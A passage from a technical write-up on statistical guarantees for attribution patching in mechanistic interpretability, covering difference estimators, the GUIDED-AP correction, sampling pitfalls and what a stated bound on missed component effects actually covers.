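Survey statisticians have used this difference estimator since the 1970s. Prediction-powered inference is a recent framework for combining machine-learning predictions with a few exact measurements. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the framework's standard estimator of a mean is the same formula. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) also acknowledges the connection.

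The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as they don't depend on the sample. AtP scores meet this condition because the researcher calculates them before drawing any components. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) gives a version for unequal sampling probabilities, which divides each sampled component's error by its probability of being drawn.

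The standard error depends on how much the errors vary, not the effects:

r · √( (1 − s/r) · v_e/s ),

where v_e is the variance of the errors. Suppose the scores in R sum to 1,000 nats, and in a sample of 10,000 the true effect sizes exceed the scores by an average of 0.0002 nats. The estimated total is 1,000 + 200 = 1,200 nats. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.002 nats, the standard error is about 20 nats. Without the scores, and with a standard deviation of 0.005 nats for the effects, it would be about 50. Matching the lower figure would take about six times as many passes.

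Poor scores can make the estimate less precise, because subtracting an unrelated number from each effect adds variation. Mozer describes a tuned version that multiplies the scores by a factor λ. A value of 1 uses the scores in full, and a value of 0 ignores them. The best value depends on how well the scores predict the effects.

The average error across all components may also be wrong for particular groups. Mozer shows that a shared correction biases a comparison between two groups if the predictions have different average errors in each, and that more measurements don't remove the bias. For example, if AtP underestimates the effects of queries more than those of neurons, a shared correction will make queries look less important than they are. The researcher can avoid this by estimating a separate correction for each type.

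The method helps little with severe misses. AtP's error on a missed component is nearly as large as the component's effect, so the errors have almost the same heavy tail as the effects. The scores also don't lower the minimum upper bound from a uniform sample, which is 298 nats even if every sampled effect is zero, because components with low scores could still have effects at the 1-nat cap.

### Correcting unmeasured estimates with GUIDED-AP

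Zhang and colleagues use sampled errors to correct the estimates for individual components. Their method, GUIDED-AP, makes 256 exact measurements in each layer for a single prompt pair:

1. Rank the layer's neurons by |Î(n)| and divide them into eight equal strata.
2. Patch eight random neurons from each stratum. These 64 neurons form the pilot.
3. Find the median of their errors, I(n) − Î(n).
4. Patch the 192 neurons outside the pilot that have the largest |Î(n)|.
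5. Use the exact effects for the 256 measured neurons and add the median error to every other estimate.

The correction helps when most of the errors have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDED-AP with verifying the largest scores for the same running time. On Gemma-2-9B, where 256 measurements cover 1.8% of a layer's neurons, GUIDED-AP's mean absolute error was 17% lower on naming a person, 26% lower on completing facts and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement. It was 11% to 24% lower on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% lower on Qwen3-32B.

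The pilot has to represent the unmeasured neurons. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the 256 neurons with the highest scores and applied it to the rest, the mean error rose in eight of nine settings and almost doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks. On Gemma, uniform pilots gave almost the same results as stratified ones. Using the median beat using the mean in all nine settings.

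These gains concern average error. Zhang and colleagues also measured recall of the ten neurons with the largest effects, which was nearly perfect on Gemma with or without the correction. That is reassuring about AtP on these tasks, but it means AtP missed too few of these neurons to provide much of a test of whether GUIDED-AP finds missed components.

Their theorem has the same focus. It states that the reduction in total absolute error is

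H_U − E_U − C.

H_U is how much the best possible shift would improve the unmeasured estimates, E_U is the loss from having to estimate that shift, and C is the error that extra verification would have removed instead. All three terms are sums over many components, so one severe miss affects them little.

For example, suppose AtP underestimates the effect of one neuron in a layer of 14,336 by 0.5 nats and the effects of the others by 0.001. Adding 0.001 nats to every estimate reduces the average error by about 97%, but the largest error falls only from 0.500 to 0.499. The pilot has less than a 0.5% chance of including that neuron, and even if it did, the neuron would barely move the median. The theorem's probability guarantee covers only how close the pilot median is to the middle of the error distribution, so it doesn't limit the errors at the extremes.

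### Learning from other prompts

GUIDED-AP can also learn each component's usual error from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 measurements of attention heads across 50 prompts, then used the average errors to correct the estimates of the heads' average effects on 100 new prompts, without any patching on those prompts. For fact completion, this reduced the error by 75% on Qwen3-8B and 79% on Qwen2.5-7B, with measurements for only 13% to 18% of the heads.

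The results on other tasks were weaker. On the task of naming a person, the correction increased the error on Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. Zhang and colleagues say this is consistent with selection bias, because they had measured heads with large scores. They found no clear gain on verb agreement, and the correction did not clearly improve recall of the ten largest average effects on any task.

They also used the earlier errors to choose which heads to verify on each new prompt. With 16 measurements per prompt and a projected 10,000 prompts, this reduced the error on naming a person by 12% with Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% with Qwen2.5-7B. On facts, it raised the error by about a fifth on both models. In one setting, a related version that learns from curvature reduced the average error by 11%, but recall of the ten largest effects fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

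### When the scores misdirect the sample

The main danger in using AtP scores to guide the draws is that a component the search missed because of its low score is also unlikely to be sampled. Suppose the average score in R is 0.001 nats, but a missed component with an effect of 0.5 nats has a score of 0.00001. If components are drawn in proportion to their scores, 10,000 draws have about a 0.01% chance of including it, compared with 1% for 10,000 uniform draws.

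The estimated total is still right on average, but only because of the rare samples that include the component. In those samples, the formula multiplies the component's effect by 10,000 to compensate for its low probability of selection, which adds 5,000 nats to the estimate. In all other samples, the component adds nothing. A component with a score of exactly zero would never be sampled, so the estimate would be too low on average.

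The researcher can limit this harm by reserving a share u of the draws for uniform sampling. With scores as the size measure c(n), the probability of choosing component n on each draw becomes

q(n) = u/r + (1 − u) · c(n)/C.

Each component's sampling probability is then at least u/r, however low its score. The method of Shekhar and colleagues allows any sampling probabilities, so its bounds remain valid for the mixture as long as there is a cap on each effect.

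For 10,000 draws from a million components, different shares give the following results. The count bound uses only the uniform draws and assumes that none of them reaches θ.

| Share of uniform draws | Chance of drawing the missed component | 95% limit on the number reaching θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | none |
| 20% | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| 50% | 0.5% | about 600 |
| 100% | 1% | 298 |

Reserving half the draws for uniform sampling therefore at most doubles the limit that a fully uniform sample would give, and leaves 5,000 passes for components that look suspicious based on the scores, the curvature or what the researcher knows about AtP's failures. If the researcher finds no large effect in these guided draws, the limit of 600 still holds. A large effect would reveal a missed component that 10,000 uniform draws would probably not have included.

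## What exactly does a stated bound guarantee?

Suppose a researcher runs the group-patching diagnostic on 120 prompt pairs and reports with 99% confidence that no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect above 0.05 nats. This claim is much narrower than a general statement about the model. The test requires that components barely interact and that group effects are close to normal. Even when both conditions hold, the claim can be true and the search can still have missed something most people would consider important.

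### What 99% confidence means

The model, the prompts and the effects are fixed, and only the masks and the choice of prompt pair for each pass are random. The 99% means that if the researcher repeated the procedure many times with new random draws, the bound would be at least as large as the largest missed effect in at least 99% of the repetitions.

The 99% confidence level means that the diagnostic clears at most 1% of searches that missed a component with an effect above 0.05 nats. It is not the probability that a cleared search missed no such component, which also depends on how often searches miss one and how often the diagnostic clears a search that missed none. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 searches miss one, and the diagnostic clears 80% of the other 900. It clears 720 searches that missed none and at most one that missed a large component, so nearly every cleared search is sound. Now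 suppose 900 of the 1,000 searches miss one, and the researcher uses so few passes that the diagnostic clears only 5% of the other 100. With the same 1% error rate, it clears five searches that missed none and up to nine that missed a large component, so up to 64% of the cleared searches missed one.

The 99% confidence also applies to each bound separately. A researcher who publishes separate bounds for 20 behaviours has up to an 18% chance of publishing at least one that is too low, if the bounds are independent. Raising the confidence of each to 99.95% would reduce this to 1%, but in the running example that would take about 7,300 passes per behaviour instead of 5,750.

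### Which components?

Kramár and colleagues analyse neurons and attention components separately, so a bound for one group doesn't cover the other. They also acknowledge mounting evidence that individual neurons are often not the meaningful units of a model. Those units may instead be directions, or particular combinations of activity across many neurons.

Suppose a direction is spread over 1,000 neurons, each with an effect of 0.002 nats. If the effects add up, patching the whole direction changes the metric by 2 nats, which is 40 times the stated bound, even though each neuron's effect is far below the bound. The same can happen across token positions, since a neuron at 100 positions counts as 100 components. If each component has an effect of 0.01 nats and the effects add up, patching the neuron at all 100 positions changes the metric by 1 nat.

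Researchers can look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites neuron activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Kramár and colleagues cite examples with 10 to 20 active features for 500 neurons at a token position. With so few, a researcher may be able to patch every active feature, which would make a statistical bound unnecessary. Kramár and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows whether features can be this sparse in the largest models without losing too much information.

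### Which prompts?

The 120 pairs in the name set come from six names: Michael, Jessica, Ashley, Joshua, David and Sarah. A component that responds only to "Emily" has no effect on any of these pairs, so the bound does not cover its effect on other prompts. To make a claim about names in general, the researcher would have to draw a new prompt pair from a much wider list for each pass.

Changing the prompts can also change which components a search finds. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted copying circuits that were consistently larger for rare tokens. Even repeated searches with tokens of similar frequency gave different circuits, although the circuits performed the same computation.

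The contrasting prompts matter just as much, because a component can have an effect only if its activation differs between the two prompts. The Barcelona and Beijing prompts have the same layout, a city followed by the word "Country". A component that detects this layout would have almost the same activation on both, and therefore almost no effect, even if the model could not answer without it. The same component could have a large effect if the contrasting prompt were unrelated text.

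Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, studied two known circuits in GPT-2 small, one for naming a person and one for choosing a later year. They found that the source of the replacement activations could reverse the comparison between disabling the circuit alone and disabling the whole model. When they used activations from contrasting prompts, disabling the circuit alone changed the model's behaviour more. This pattern disappeared when they set activations to zero instead.

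### Which direction of patching, and which metric?

The diagnostic copies activations from the contrasting prompt into a run on the clean prompt. Researchers call this noising. Denoising instead restores one clean activation in a run on the contrasting prompt. Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour.

Noising and denoising can give opposite results. For the redundant pair D and E in the earlier five-component example, patching either one alone has no effect because the other still works. But if both carry contrasting activations, restoring either one lowers the metric by 2.00 nats. So a bound near zero for noising is compatible with a 2-nat effect for denoising. The opposite happens in a chain, where patching any one component breaks the chain, but restoring one does nothing if all the components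 carry contrasting activations.

Kramár and colleagues found that AtP* performed notably worse on the name set when they measured effects by denoising, and they could not satisfactorily explain why. A researcher interested in denoising should therefore run a separate diagnostic for it.

The metric can also hide an effect. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens and the correct one's logit is 8 higher. A patch that reduces this logit difference by 2 raises the negative log-probability by only 0.002 nats, because the correct token's probability is still almost 1, so the component easily meets the 0.05-nat bound. Conversely, if a patch halves the probability of both tokens, the logit difference doesn't change, but the negative log-probability rises by 0.69 nats.

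Kramár and colleagues present some evidence that AtP* ranks components about equally well under three metrics. This is useful for the search, but it doesn't mean a bound on one metric applies to another.

### What averaging over prompts hides

The diagnostic bounds |I(n)|, the size of the average effect over all prompt pairs. Averaging dilutes the effects of components that matter on only some pairs, such as the name-specific components Kramár and colleagues observed.

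The structure of the name set shows how large the dilution can be. Each pair uses three different names in order, which gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 pairs. Each name is the correct answer in 20 pairs, and each clean prompt appears in four. If a component has the same effect wherever it matters and none elsewhere, a bound of 0.05 nats allows these effects:

| Where the component matters | Number of pairs | Largest effect on those pairs (nats) |
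|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 120 | 0.05 |
| One name as the correct answer | 20 | 0.30 |
| One clean prompt | 4 | 1.50 |
| One pair | 1 | 6.00 |

An effect of 6 nats divides the probability of the correct token by about 400. A component could have an effect this large on one pair and still meet the bound.

Effects of opposite sign can hide a component that matters on every pair. Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio,

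1 − |Σ I(n; x, x′)| / Σ |I(n; x, x′)|,

where both sums run over the prompt pairs. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. Suppose a component has an effect of +0.55 nats on half the pairs and −0.45 on the other half. Its average effect is 0.05 nats, but the average size of its effects is 0.50, so the ratio is 0.9. In general, the average size is |I(n)| divided by one minus the ratio, so the bound does not limit it unless the researcher also knows the ratio.

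AtP averages the absolute values of its estimates, so it can rank a component highly even when the component's positive and negative effects cancel on average. But if AtP underestimates that component for another reason, such as saturation, the diagnostic may also miss it because its average effect is small.

Averaging is reasonable if the researcher only wants to find components that matter across the whole task. For a claim about every prompt pair, the researcher can run the diagnostic on each pair separately. The intersection–union argument still applies, so the extra tests need no correction. In the running example, with an S of 0.5 nats on every pair, this would take about 7,100 passes per pair and 850,000 in total, compared with 120 million to patch a million components on all 120 pairs. Dividing the pairs into six groups by the correct name would reduce the total to about 38,000 passes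 if effects vary little within each group.

### Stopping when the bound looks good

A researcher might recalculate the bound as the passes come in and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05 nats. This gives the test several chances to clear the search by mistake.

Suppose one missed component has an effect of exactly 0.05 nats and all the others are easy to rule out. With a single test at 99% confidence, the chance of wrongly clearing the search is 1%. That chance rises to about 4% if the researcher checks after each tenth of the budget, and to about 10% with a hundred evenly spaced checks. With no limit on the number of passes, the researcher would eventually clear the search by chance.

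The simplest solution is to fix the number of passes in advance, using a pilot to estimate S. A researcher who wants to keep checking can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds with at most an α chance that any of them is too low. The betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas produces such a sequence for the average effect in a one-at-a-time sample.

For group patching, an easy way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the permitted error among the checks. At check number k, the researcher uses an error rate of

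α / (k(k + 1)).

These rates add up to less than α however many checks there are. With α at 1%, the tenth check uses a rate of 0.009%, which raises the critical value from 2.33 to 3.74 standard errors. In the running example, this makes the bound about 19% higher for the same number of passes. The normal approximation also has to be accurate further into the tail.

### Choosing K and reusing data

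Changing K after seeing the results is safe in one case. Suppose the researcher first fixes the AtP ranking and the threshold of 0.05 nats, then calculates U(n) for every component from a single set of masks and picks the smallest K for which every component below the top K has a U(n) under 0.05. The claim that all components below the top K have effects under 0.05 nats can be false only if U(n) is too low for one particular component, the lowest-ranked one whose effect is at least 0.05 nats. This happens at most 1% of the time.

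This argument fails if the researcher chooses K and the threshold together, because the largest remaining effect may belong to a different component at each K. With ten such components and independent estimates, the chance that at least one U(n) is too low is almost 10%. Drawing new masks for each K is also risky, since every new set is another chance to clear the same component by mistake.

Researchers can safely use the same prompts for AtP and for the diagnostic, because the AtP scores don't depend on the masks and the claim is about those prompts. But if they search by group patching instead and verify the components with the highest |d(n)|, they need fresh masks to bound the rest. The remaining components will include any with large effects whose estimates were low by chance, as they do after patching the components with the highest U(n).

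### How other guarantees differ

Shi and colleagues test whole circuits. They check whether a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of all random circuits do, using a sample of 100 random circuits and a binomial test at the 5% level. To pass, the proposed circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100. A pass still allows up to a tenth of random circuits to be better, and it sets no limit on the effect of any component outside the circuit.

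Shi and colleagues also test whether each connection in a circuit is necessary. Unlike the AtP* diagnostic, this test needs a Bonferroni correction, because a single rejection is enough to conclude that the circuit contains an unnecessary connection. Two of their other tests take the ideal property as the null hypothesis, for example that the circuit performs as well as the full model. A circuit can pass these tests only because there is too little data, and they acknowledge that they did not study how often this happens.

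*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) provides guarantees without sampling error. It uses a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output, to show that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's. One version of the guarantee covers every input in a continuous region around the chosen examples. Another covers every set of replacement activations that inputs in such a region can produce outside the circuit. In the paper's experiments, circuits found with ordinary zero or mean patching met this second standard only 33% to 63% of the time.

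Their theory could bound the largest missed effect with certainty. They prove that, under certain conditions, a circuit that meets the standard will still meet it when more components are added. Adding back everything except one component leaves only that component patched, so patching it can't change the output by more than δ. But one condition is that any mixture of activations from different inputs could also come from a single input. This is unlikely to hold in a deep network, where later activations depend on earlier ones.

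Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that a circuit won't change if someone makes small changes to the set of examples. They run a search 1,000 times, each time deleting every example with probability p_del. If the search includes a component with probability above τ, they certify it as part of the circuit, and if it excludes the component with probability above τ, they certify it as outside. They make no decision about the rest. With 99.9% confidence, the certified decisions stay the same after any

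r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p_del)⌋

insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. For image models, they usually set p_del to 0.6 and τ to 0.95, which gives r = 1. With more examples they could delete a larger share, and reached values of r as high as 59.

This guarantee covers what the search selects, not how large the effects are. If the search used AtP and consistently underestimated a saturated key's effect, the method would certify that the key is outside the circuit. Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake certified circuits for complete explanations.

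The guarantees also differ in the models that researchers have tested them on and in what they cost:

| Guarantee | What it covers | Models tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtP* diagnostic | Each screened-out component, patched alone on the chosen prompts | Pythia-12B | 5,750 forward passes in the running example |
| Comparison with random circuits | At least 90% of random circuits | GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and smaller transformers | Evaluating 100 random circuits per test |
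| Verified circuits | Every input or replacement activation in a continuous region | Small image networks | About 3 to 90 minutes per circuit |
| Certified circuits | Every set of examples within r changes | GPT-2 small and three image models | About 2.4 times the running time of the original search |

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. For a model with billions of parameters, the AtP* diagnostic is the most practical of the four, and it is the only one designed to bound the effects of individual missed components.

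### What to report with a bound

A reader needs the following information to interpret a bound and repeat the procedure:

- the model, the type of component, and how many components the search screened out
- the prompt pairs, and whether they are the whole set of interest or a random sample from a larger one
- the direction of patching, the metric, and the metric's value on the clean prompts
- whether the bound applies to the average effect or to each prompt pair, with the cancellation ratios of the verified components if it applies to the average
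- the confidence level, the inclusion probability p, the number of passes, and the smallest number of masks that included any one component
- when the researcher chose K, the threshold and the number of passes, and how many other bounds the researcher calculated
- whether the masks were new or came from the search, and whether they included the verified components
- the results of any checks for interactions and for the shape of the group effects
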